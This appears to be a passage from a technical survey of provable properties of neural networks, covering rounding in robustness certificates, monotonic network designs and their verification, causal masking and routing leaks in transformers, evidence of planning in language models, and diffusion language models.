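Allowing for rounding reduced certified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Running the network a second time with 64-bit numbers gave a better estimate of the errors and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in the norm calculation with 64-bit numbers and strictly accounted for their rounding. This cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to about 20 seconds.

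With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing. This matters for LipNeXt, which was trained in a 16-bit format to save time. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Murray tested only fully connected networks far smaller than LipNeXt, so those tests can't be used to estimate how much of the 41.2% would remain after fully accounting for rounding.

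### Checking a certificate before relying on it

A developer should first calculate safe upper bounds for the norms of the final stored weights, even if the architecture is supposed to guarantee them, because rounding the weights to fewer digits after training can push a norm above 1.

The GloRo faults suggest two quick tests of the certifier. If the activation between two layers is ReLU or another function that scales in proportion to its input, halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights should leave every radius unchanged. An input whose top two logits are equal should get a radius of zero.

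The developer should then search for adversarial examples inside the certified radii, running the network on the same hardware and in the same number format as in deployment. Finding even one means that the proof, the certifier or the arithmetic is wrong. The search should include inputs very close to the edge of the certified region, where a small error in the radius is easiest to detect.

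## Making an output rise with an input in monotonic networks

In a monotonic network, the output never falls when chosen inputs rise and the others stay fixed. For example, a lender may want a network in which one more missed payment can never lower an applicant's risk score. A Lipschitz bound can't guarantee this because it limits how much the output can change, not whether it rises or falls.

### The simplest construction

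Let S be the set of chosen inputs. A function f is monotonic in S if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is at least as large as x in every input in S and equal to x in all the others. Monotonicity is full if S contains every input and partial otherwise. If the output should fall as an input rises, the designer first negates that input.

The simplest design uses non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, such as ReLU. Suppose a unit computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Raising xᵢ by d > 0 adds wᵢd ≥ 0 to the sum, so neither the sum nor the unit's output falls. The inputs to the next layer therefore rise or stay the same, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output. The biases b can have either sign. For partial monotonicity, only the weights on paths that start at an input in S must be non-negative.

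Take the one-unit network f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1):

| (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 2.5 | 5 |

Neither input decreases from one row to the next, so the output can't decrease either. The guarantee doesn't determine whether (2, 0) or (0, 3) has the higher output, because each is larger in one input. This network outputs 2 for (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 3), but swapping the weights 1 and 0.5 would change those outputs to 0 and 4.

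Other parts of a network can break monotonicity even if every weight is non-negative. Layer normalization starts by subtracting the average of a layer's values from each of them. When the values rise from (1, 0) to (3, 0), the results change from (0.5, −0.5) to (1.5, −1.5), so the second one falls. Batch normalization multiplies each value by a learned factor, which can become negative during training. Data preparation can also make a provably monotonic network give unreasonable outputs. If an unknown number of missed payments is recorded as −1, a network whose estimate of risk can only rise with missed payments must rate an unknown history as at least as safe as a clean one.

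### Why ReLU makes these networks convex

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex in its inputs, so it cannot represent the many monotonic functions that are not convex. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights or applying ReLU to the sum gives another convex function.

The function min(x, 1) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, so its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1. A convex function's value at 1 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, here 0.5, so these convex networks can't fit min(x, 1). If a network is within c of the target at all three points, then 1 − c ≤ 0.5 + c, so c is at least 0.25 however large the network is. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give a similar example, √x between 0 and 1, which these networks always miss by at least 1/8 somewhere.

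This is a serious limitation because many real effects level off. For example, a lender usually learns more from the first year of a borrower's credit history than from the twentieth.

### Constructions that can level off

**Bounded activations.** The oldest remedy keeps the non-negative weights but replaces ReLU with a bounded S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, whose slope first increases and then decreases. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of threshold units, which step from 0 to 1, can approximate every continuous monotonic function on a bounded domain. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2025) point out that bounded units flatten out at both ends, where training makes little progress. The network's output is also bounded, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

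Sill's min-max network (1998) computes several linear functions with non-negative weights, divides them into groups, takes the largest value in each group and outputs the smallest of those. Maxima and minima of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing, so the result is monotonic. For example, with x in one group and the constant 1 in another, the output is min(x, 1). These networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function, but they are hard to train because only one linear function determines the output for a given input, so training on that input adjusts only that function's weights. Igel (2024) replaced the maxima and minima with smooth versions so that each input adjusts more of the weights.

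A lattice stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them, as *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes. Suppose the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. At the center, the output is their average, 0.45. The slope in x₁ is 0.6(1 − x₂) + 0.2x₂, a weighted average of the differences along the bottom and top edges. If the stored values never decrease as x₁ increases, both differences are non-negative, so the slope is too. Designers can impose this order along some inputs and leave the others unconstrained.

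A fine enough grid can approximate any continuous function that meets the monotonicity constraints, but the table of grid values grows quickly with the number of inputs. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) notes that D inputs need 2ᴰ entries even with two grid values each, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a billion for thirty. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines many small lattices, each taking a few values, with monotonic linear layers and one-input curves. The guarantee depends on the optimizer, which moves the parameters back into the allowed set after updates.

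**Integrating a positive function.** If g is always positive, its integral from 0 to x rises with x. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, credits this method to Wehenkel and Louppe (2019). For one monotonic input x and any other inputs z, the network computes

f(x, z) = b(z) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, z) dt,

where b is unrestricted and softplus, for example, keeps g positive. The slope in x is g itself, so the formula can represent any smooth function that rises in x. To compute the integral, though, the program must run g at many points for every prediction, and the approximation can break the guarantee. With a single sample at the midpoint, the estimate is x·g(x/2). If g is 1 below t = 1 and almost 0 above it, the estimate is 1.9 at x = 1.9 but almost 0 at x = 2.1. More points make such drops smaller without ruling them out, unless the points stay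 in place as x changes.

**Mixing convex and concave activations.** The reflected ReLU, −ReLU(−z), equals min(z, 0), which is concave and never decreases. One such unit can represent min(x, 1) as 1 + min(x − 1, 0). *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) divides each layer's units among an ordinary activation such as ReLU, its reflection and a bounded function. The designer has to choose the division in advance.

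Sartor and colleagues proved that a bounded activation function is unnecessary. Four layers that alternate between ReLU and its reflection can approximate any continuous monotonic function, and so can four layers of plain ReLU whose weights are all zero or negative. The function min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows why negative weights work. It has a weight of −1 before the ReLU and another after it. The two reversals cancel, so the output never falls as x rises, but the curve bends downward instead of upward.

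One design lets each weight have either sign. A positive weight w multiplies ReLU(x) and a negative one multiplies ReLU(−x), so neither product falls as x rises. Training can therefore adjust the weights freely, without mapping them to non-negative values.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte et al., 2023) starts with a network whose Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the output can fall as an input rises, then adds a linear term in that input with enough upward slope to cancel the steepest possible fall.

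### What monotonicity costs in size

A design that can approximate every monotonic function may still need an enormous network to do so. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotonic function of d inputs that an ordinary threshold network can approximate with a number of units polynomial in d, while a threshold network with only non-negative weights needs exponentially many. Negative weights can therefore greatly reduce the number of units needed, even for a monotonic function. The function is artificial, so the result does not show how many units a network would need for ordinary data.

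For networks that output many features instead of one score, *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proves that monotonic features can separate the same groups of examples as unrestricted ones, using at most twice as many features. The proof writes a function as one rising function minus another. For example, (x − 1)² equals x² − (2x − 1), and both x² and 2x − 1 rise between 0 and 2. If an unrestricted layer comes after the monotonic features, the final output is therefore not guaranteed to rise with the input, because that layer can subtract one feature from another.

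### How accurate monotonic networks are

Krasnov and colleagues built a monotonic version of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The network computes each of a curve's coefficients by adding the exponential of a free parameter to the previous coefficient, so the coefficients always increase.

Researchers usually compare monotonic networks on five public datasets. One of them, COMPAS, holds records of criminal defendants, which networks use to predict reoffending. It is a common but contested benchmark in fairness research. The other four concern loan defaults, heart disease, comments on blog posts and the fuel economy of cars. All five are partially monotonic, with 2 to 8 monotonic inputs each.

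| Network | COMPAS, accuracy | Loans, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Blogs, error | Cars, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Nolte et al. | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
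| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Smooth min-max, best version | 69.5% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 0.154 | 7.51 |
| MonoKAN | 69.0% | 65.3% | 89.0% | 0.155 | 6.2 |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The last three rows come from Krasnov and colleagues and the rest from Sartor and colleagues. MonoKAN is an earlier monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network. Krasnov and colleagues left Sartor and colleagues' network out of their comparison, although it has the best published figures here for heart disease and blogs. MonoKAN has the lowest error on cars, but the error of Krasnov and colleagues' network varied by ±4.2, too much to tell which is better. On COMPAS and loans, the best six designs are within half a percentage point of each other, so ease of training is a better reason to choose among them.

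The plain sigmoid network does surprisingly well. But *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found that a basic positive-weight network did poorly on most of six public datasets, so results for the simplest design seem to depend heavily on how developers build and train it.

Monotonicity can also improve accuracy when the true relationship is monotonic. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to fit random polynomials that increase with every input. With six inputs, the typical squared error was 0.05 for their monotonic network and about 16,000 for an unrestricted one of the same type. An error that large also suggests the unrestricted network was an unusually poor choice for this task.

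### Checking a finished network instead

A network can be monotonic without any of these constructions. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) contains a negative weight but never decreases, because its slope is 0, then 1, then 0 again. If training changes the second coefficient from −1 to −1.2, the slope beyond x = 1 becomes −0.2 and the function is no longer monotonic.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, automatically check whether a trained network is monotonic. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope depends only on which units are active. Their program gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, then uses an integer-programming solver to find the smallest slope that any allowed input can produce. If this slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic. Otherwise, they increase a penalty on negative slopes and train again.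 The search becomes impractical with around a thousand such variables, but a solver that stops early can still return a lower bound on the slope, which proves the network monotonic if it is zero or more. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time and require each pair to be monotonic. This test can reject a network that is monotonic as a whole.

Plotting the output against one input at a time can't replace a search for violations. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS dataset and found a defendant whose score rose with each of the four monotonic inputs when they varied one at a time. When several of these inputs changed together, there was a violation.

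In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) correct the network's predictions instead. Suppose a network values otherwise identical houses with two, three and four rooms at $200,000, $190,000 and $210,000. For each house, a solver finds the highest value the network gives to any otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer, and this becomes the corrected value. The corrected values are $200,000, $200,000 and $210,000. They can never fall as rooms are added, because each extra room only adds candidates to the search. This holds for any weights, but only when the solver corrects the network's predictions.

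On the car data, up to half of the examples had a violation before correction. The correction changed the average squared error from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which inputs had to be monotonic, and left accuracy on heart disease at 85%. This is better evidence than the table above that monotonicity reduces accuracy only slightly on such data, since it compares the same network with and without the correction. However, each corrected prediction took a few extra seconds, and larger networks took longer. Searching for the worst violation anywhere took 48 minutes for a single input.

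Wurm shows that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is, in the worst case, as hard as certifying its robustness, apart from a modest amount of computation to convert one problem into the other. The same solvers can therefore do both. This was already known for ReLU networks, but Wurm proves it more directly and extends the result to other activations. For sigmoid networks, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as the problems in a class that theorists believe to be harder still. If a network is monotonic by construction, checking the signs of its weights takes one pass through them.

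### Using monotonicity to certify other systems

A monotonic network can make a different property quick to check. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use one to prove that a system, such as a road network, never reaches an unsafe state. In the road example, the state x lists the traffic density on each stretch of road, and F(x) is the state one step later. They train a network B to act as a barrier. B must be at or below a limit δ for all starting states and above δ for all unsafe ones, and whenever B(x) is at or below δ, B(F(x)) must be too. If these conditions hold, the system can never get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

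Checking the last condition normally requires samples throughout a space with one dimension per road. But in this model, more traffic now never means less traffic later, so F is monotonic, and B is monotonic by construction. Every state x in a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b therefore satisfies B(x) ≥ B(a) and B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(b)). The whole box passes if B(F(b)) ≤ δ, or if B(a) > δ, since the condition then applies to none of its states.

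This method certified a traffic model with 1,000 states in about nine minutes. It certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a power grid, in about thirteen minutes, using 13,666 simulator queries. One of the two rival methods did not finish within 12 hours on either system, and the other ran out of memory.

The proof assumes that the system is monotonic, which Alavi and colleagues infer from knowledge of the system rather than from tests. It also requires the unsafe states to be those above some limit, as with congestion or a drug overdose. The search for B can fail even if the system is safe. The certificate covers the simulated system, so it may not hold for the real one if the simulator is inaccurate.

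### Credit scoring

Wurm writes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Tan, more cautiously, writes that supervisors' guidance requires risk models to be sound and explainable, and that monotonicity is a standard way to meet that expectation, but no rule requires it for every raw input.

Lenders can often get monotonicity without a neural network. They summarize an applicant's history with averages, maxima and counts, which all rise with their inputs, and pass these to decision trees with monotonic constraints. Tan argues that researchers should compare new monotonic networks with this method instead of with unrestricted networks. On synthetic credit histories, Tan's network, which learns its own summaries, beat a fixed set of hand-made summaries by up to 0.019 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad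 case above a random good one. The gap was widest when the fixed set did not match how quickly old events stopped mattering. Against the best hand-made alternative, the difference was never more than 0.004.

The guarantee covers the direction of an effect but not its size. A network that adds 0.000001 to the risk score for each missed payment satisfies it, and so does one whose score doesn't depend on missed payments at all. The lender also chooses the threshold for rejection, so if it rejects applicants who score above 0.50, a rise from 0.31 to 0.34 doesn't change the decision.

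The condition that other inputs stay fixed also excludes many real changes. A new missed payment may change the applicant's total debt and the time since the last missed payment, and if the network is unrestricted in those inputs, the risk score may fall. Applicants can also misreport an input. A risk score that never rises with income gives them a reason to overstate their income, which the network cannot verify.

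### Malware detection

Malware authors can try to fool a detector by adding harmless content to a malicious file. Suppose a detector computes 3 × (suspicious instructions) − 2 × (familiar harmless strings) and flags files that score above 0. A file with one suspicious instruction scores 3, but adding two harmless strings lowers its score to −1. In 2018, Fleshman et al. and Incer et al. proposed monotonic detectors, in which added content can't lower the suspicion score. If the weight on harmless strings were non-negative, the file in this example would still score at least 3.

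The proof covers only additions. An attacker can still lower the input, and possibly the score, by removing a suspicious instruction or encrypting it so that the detector doesn't recognize it. The proof also depends on using inputs that can't fall when the file grows, such as the number of suspicious instructions. A detector that is monotonic in their share of the file remains open to padding, because adding harmless instructions lowers the share.

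The constraint also prevents the detector from lowering a file's score for harmless content. A legitimate program with a few unusual instructions may therefore get the same score as malware, and raising the threshold to avoid flagging it lets more malware through. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that a detector catches any malware, since one that gives every file a score of zero is monotonic.

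### Particle-physics triggers

Particle colliders produce far more data than physicists can store, so software called a trigger decides within moments which collisions to keep. Nolte et al. built their monotonic network on a Lipschitz-bounded one that the LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has adopted, and they say this use was their original motivation. Physicists looking for particles that travel a measurable distance before decaying might require that a longer distance never lower the network's score for a collision.

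A badly aligned sensor can give the trigger a false distance, and the score will rise with that value just as it would with a true one. The amount of storage largely determines the threshold, so a collision with a high score can still be discarded. If an unexpected particle affects only quantities that the network does not receive, monotonicity in distance will not help to find it.

### Why these rules sound meaningful

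The 'guarantee that "one more missed payment never lowers the risk" is proved for a position in the network's input list, such as the first number. People decide what that number records and in which direction risk increases. If a programmer swaps two columns by mistake, so that "payments made on time" arrives where "payments missed" should be, the proof still holds, and the network penalizes reliable customers.

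Monotonicity is therefore most useful for tables, where each column has a name and people already agree on whether the output should rise or fall with it. The pixels in a photograph have no such agreed direction. An engineer could easily build a network whose "pedestrian" score never falls when a pixel gets brighter, but pedestrians are not brighter than roads, so the rule would make the network worse.

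## Blocking information from later tokens with causal masks

A causal mask guarantees that a network's output at position i depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to i. Most large language models use one. They process text as a sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and their output at position i gives a probability for each token that could come at position i + 1. The mask prevents the network from copying the token it is supposed to predict.

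### How attention works and where the mask goes

At every layer, a transformer holds one vector hᵢ for each position. Most of its operations work on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query, determines how much position i draws on position j. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values:

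yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ + mᵢₗ).

The mask is the table of numbers mᵢⱼ. Each is 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ if j > i.

Suppose the second of three tokens has attention scores (1, 2, 5) for the three tokens in order. The mask changes the 5 to −∞, whose exponential is 0, so the softmax gives weights (0.269, 0.731, 0). Without the mask, the weights would be (0.017, 0.047, 0.936), and the network would take almost all its information from the token it has to predict.

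The mask has to come before the softmax. Setting the 0.936 to zero after the softmax would leave the other two weights dependent on the third token, because the softmax divides them by a sum computed partly from its score. If that score fell from 5 to 2, the first weight would rise from 0.017 to 0.155 and the second from 0.047 to 0.422.

The guarantee for the whole network follows by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on token xᵢ and the number i. Suppose every vector entering a layer depends only on tokens up to its own position. The layer computes its new vector at position i from the vectors at positions 1 to i, because every other attention weight is zero. None of those vectors depends on a token after i, so the new one doesn't either. The same is therefore true after every layer, and of the outputs, which the network computes separately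 at each position.

The proof holds for any weights, even if every position has its own, as in the version of the transformer that *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses for its analysis. Attention can amplify a change in its input without limit, but it multiplies any change in a masked value by zero.

### What the guarantee makes possible

A language model that writes one token at a time is called autoregressive. It assigns a text the probability

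p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The mask lets one pass over a 1,000-token text predict the next token at every position, each prediction made without access to the token being predicted. Training can therefore use every position at once.

The mask also saves computation when the model generates text. Adding a token to the end leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, so software can store their keys and values and reuse them. To generate 1,000 tokens, the program then processes each position only once. Without the stored keys and values, it would process 1 position, then 2, then 3 and so on, or 500,500 in total.

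A stricter mask can also limit how much earlier text an output depends on. If each position in a layer can use only itself and the w − 1 positions before it, then after L layers an output depends on at most the last L(w − 1) + 1 tokens. With w = 3 and two layers, output 10 depends only on tokens 6 to 10. This limit applies to a single pass. When the model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input, so information from far back can still reach later outputs through the tokens generated in between.

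### Masks before the transformer

*MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) masks the weights of an ordinary layered network. It gives each hidden unit a number m, connects that unit only to inputs 1 to m, and connects output d only to hidden units with m < d. A path from input j to output d must pass through a unit with j ≤ m < d, so it can exist only if j < d. Output d therefore depends only on inputs before d. In deeper networks, a hidden unit may connect only to units in the layer below whose number is no higher than its own.

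PixelCNN applies causal masking to images. It predicts pixels row by row from the top left, using convolution filters whose weights are zero for the current pixel and every pixel after it. It trains on all the pixels in parallel but generates them one at a time.

van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, found that the masks also blocked pixels that the network was allowed to use. A masked 3 × 3 filter covers the pixel to the left and the three nearest pixels in the row above. Stacking such filters extends the reach, but each step to the right also requires a step up. The pixel one row up and two columns to the right therefore has no effect on the prediction, however many layers there are. This blind spot can cover a quarter of the area that the filters would otherwise reach.

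The fix for the blind spot uses two stacks of layers, one for the rows above and one for the current row. The stack for the rows above feeds into the current-row stack at every layer. A connection in the opposite direction would break the guarantee by letting in pixels below or to the right. The blind spot violated no guarantee, since a mask guarantees only that forbidden inputs have no effect on the output. Confirming that the allowed inputs can affect it requires a separate check.

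### How information gets around the mask

The proof assumes that only attention moves information between positions. Any other operation that combines positions can break the guarantee, even if the attention mask is correct.

Mixture-of-experts models are the best-documented case. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In token-choice routing, the router picks the best-scoring experts for each token using only that token's vector. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes that this preserves the guarantee. In expert-choice routing, the router picks the best-scoring tokens for each expert, which gives all experts the same amount of work.

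Suppose an expert processes the two highest-scoring of four tokens, and their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It processes tokens 1 and 3. If a different fourth token scores 0.9, the expert processes tokens 1 and 4 instead. It no longer processes token 3, so output 3 changes.

In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information this can carry. If each token goes to an average of K out of N experts and R = K/N, one layer can leak more than K·log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token. With 16 experts and two per token, nine layers can leak more than 50 bits per token, at over 5.6 bits per layer. Fifteen bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000.

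They also showed that models learn to use the leaked information during training. In a model with 2 billion weights, they had the router choose tokens from groups of 512 instead of 2,048 or 8,192, which makes the leaked information easier to use. The loss fell by about 10%, an abnormally large drop. When they shuffled the tokens before grouping them, so that a token's neighbors were no longer in its group, the drop disappeared. A developer could easily mistake the lower loss for a better model, but the gain is useless when the model generates text, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

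*Expert Threshold Routing* avoids the problem by comparing each token's score with a fixed cutoff, a running average from earlier data, instead of with other tokens' scores. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) also warns about routers that choose among tokens from several users' texts at once. One user's text can then affect another's output, and *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this.

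Averages over a sequence can also leak information from later tokens. Suppose a layer subtracts the average over all positions from each value. The values (1, 3, 2) become (−1, 1, 0). Changing the last value from 2 to 8 gives (−3, −1, 4), so the first two results change as well. Layer normalization avoids this leak because it averages only the numbers within a single position. Choosing experts from the average of a segment of text would reveal the segment's later tokens, so *Lory* (2024), a mixture-of-experts design, uses the average of the previous segment. Wang and colleagues balance the load across experts by adjusting the router between batches, because using each expert's token count from the current sequence would also leak information.

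Training software often packs several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting computation, but this causes a different fault. If tokens 1 to 3 come from a recipe and tokens 4 and 5 from a contract, an ordinary causal mask still blocks information from later tokens, but it lets output 5 depend on the unrelated recipe. To prevent this, the mask must allow position i to draw on position j only if j ≤ i and both belong to the same document.

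### Testing for leaks

One can test the guarantee by changing a later token and comparing the earlier outputs. For example, if the network runs on 20 tokens and then runs again with token 12 replaced, the logits at positions 1 to 11 should stay the same. Those at position 12 and after should change, which confirms that the replacement reached the network.

Small differences can come from rounding, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result. Changing the length of the text or the number of texts in the batch can change this order, so both should stay fixed during the test. Running the same input several times shows how large the noise is. As with equivariance, switching to 64-bit numbers shrinks rounding errors but not the differences caused by a real leak.

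Replacing a single later token is not enough to test a mixture-of-experts model for leaks, since the replacement may not change which tokens an expert gets. Testers should try many replacements at many positions. They should not rely on derivatives of the outputs, because a tiny change in a later token's vector almost never changes the selection. The derivative is therefore zero even when replacing the token has a large effect.

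The test should also run in training mode, where routing and normalization may work differently. To catch the other faults, it can be repeated with a change to a different text in the batch or to one packed document, and only the outputs for the changed text or document should differ. The outputs from a single pass should also match those from feeding in the tokens one at a time, apart from rounding. A mismatch can indicate a leak or a mistake in how the software stores keys and values.

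### Why a masked network can still plan ahead

The mask blocks information from later tokens, but a network can still predict those tokens from earlier ones. It can also compute information before it is needed. The vector at position 4 affects the output at position 9, so training may lead the network to compute something at position 4 that is useful only at position 9.

Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the information computed to predict the next token also happens to help later. To tell the two apart, they used myopic training. In ordinary training, the loss at position 9 also adjusts what the network computes at position 4. Myopic training blocks that adjustment, so it doesn't train the network to prepare for later positions.

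Ordinary training produced pre-caching on an artificial task. Each position received a random number x, and the correct output was usually x but sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this well only if it computes each sine in advance. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003, while the myopic network had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

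Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and only 0.12 of that depended on pre-caching. The effect of pre-caching grew with size in a second set of models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

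Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Their myopic training is stricter than Wu and colleagues' version because it also stops later losses from adjusting the matrices that compute the keys and values of earlier positions. This probably accounts for part of the difference, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

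Pre-caching may just mean storing an intermediate result, which is not the same as planning what to write. Rofin and colleagues found that in Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, the internal features that most influenced later outputs were less useful than others for predicting later tokens.

The clearest evidence of planning comes from rhymes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended in the added word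 70% of the time. Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

These interventions are stronger evidence than detecting a future word inside the network, because they show that the features affect what the model writes. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features.

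Smaller models plan less than larger ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and it did worse when its features for the planned word were switched off.

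Couplets were harder. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, but these did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found little sign that the models were choosing earlier words to set up the rhyme.

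*What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reports that such interventions changed both the rhyme and the words leading to it in all kinds of models. The two results are compatible if one study counts changed words as planning and the other also requires them to suit the new ending. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear rhyme information at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. These studies suggest that planning increases with size. The models they tested are much smaller than today's best, so the results don't set an upper limit on how far ahead a language model plans.

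### Language models without a causal mask

Diffusion language models drop the causal mask, so every position can use information from every other. In the most common kind, training hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated rounds. Writing 256 tokens in 32 rounds takes 32 runs of the network, instead of the 256 needed to write one token at a time, although each run processes all 256 positions. The model can also fill in a rhyme before the words that lead up to it.

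Without a causal mask, filling in one blank can change the vectors at every position, so the model can't reuse stored keys and values exactly. It also can't compute a text's probability in one pass by multiplying its predictions. A designer can keep part of the guarantee by dividing the text into blocks and masking only later blocks. Outputs then never depend on later blocks, but they can depend on later tokens within the same block.

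By late 2026, diffusion models were competitive with small, fast autoregressive models. Google's experimental open model DiffusionGemma has 26 billion weights, works on 256 tokens at once and writes over 1,000 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026). In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which writes 1,068 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small models of OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, compares it with the two companies' low and middle tiers, not their best models.

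The main argument against diffusion language models has been the amount of computation they need for training. Earlier studies estimated that they need 16 to 23 times as much as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a substantially smaller gap. It also cites evidence that diffusion models eventually overtake autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on a limited amount of text.

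### Why "almost surely" is weaker than "by construction"

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with a causal mask are almost surely injective, meaning that with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the operations in these transformers are. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line in a plane. For every pair of different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found one weight setting that gives different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving two different prompts the same vector.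 The researchers also proved that this probability is still zero after a finite number of ordinary training steps.

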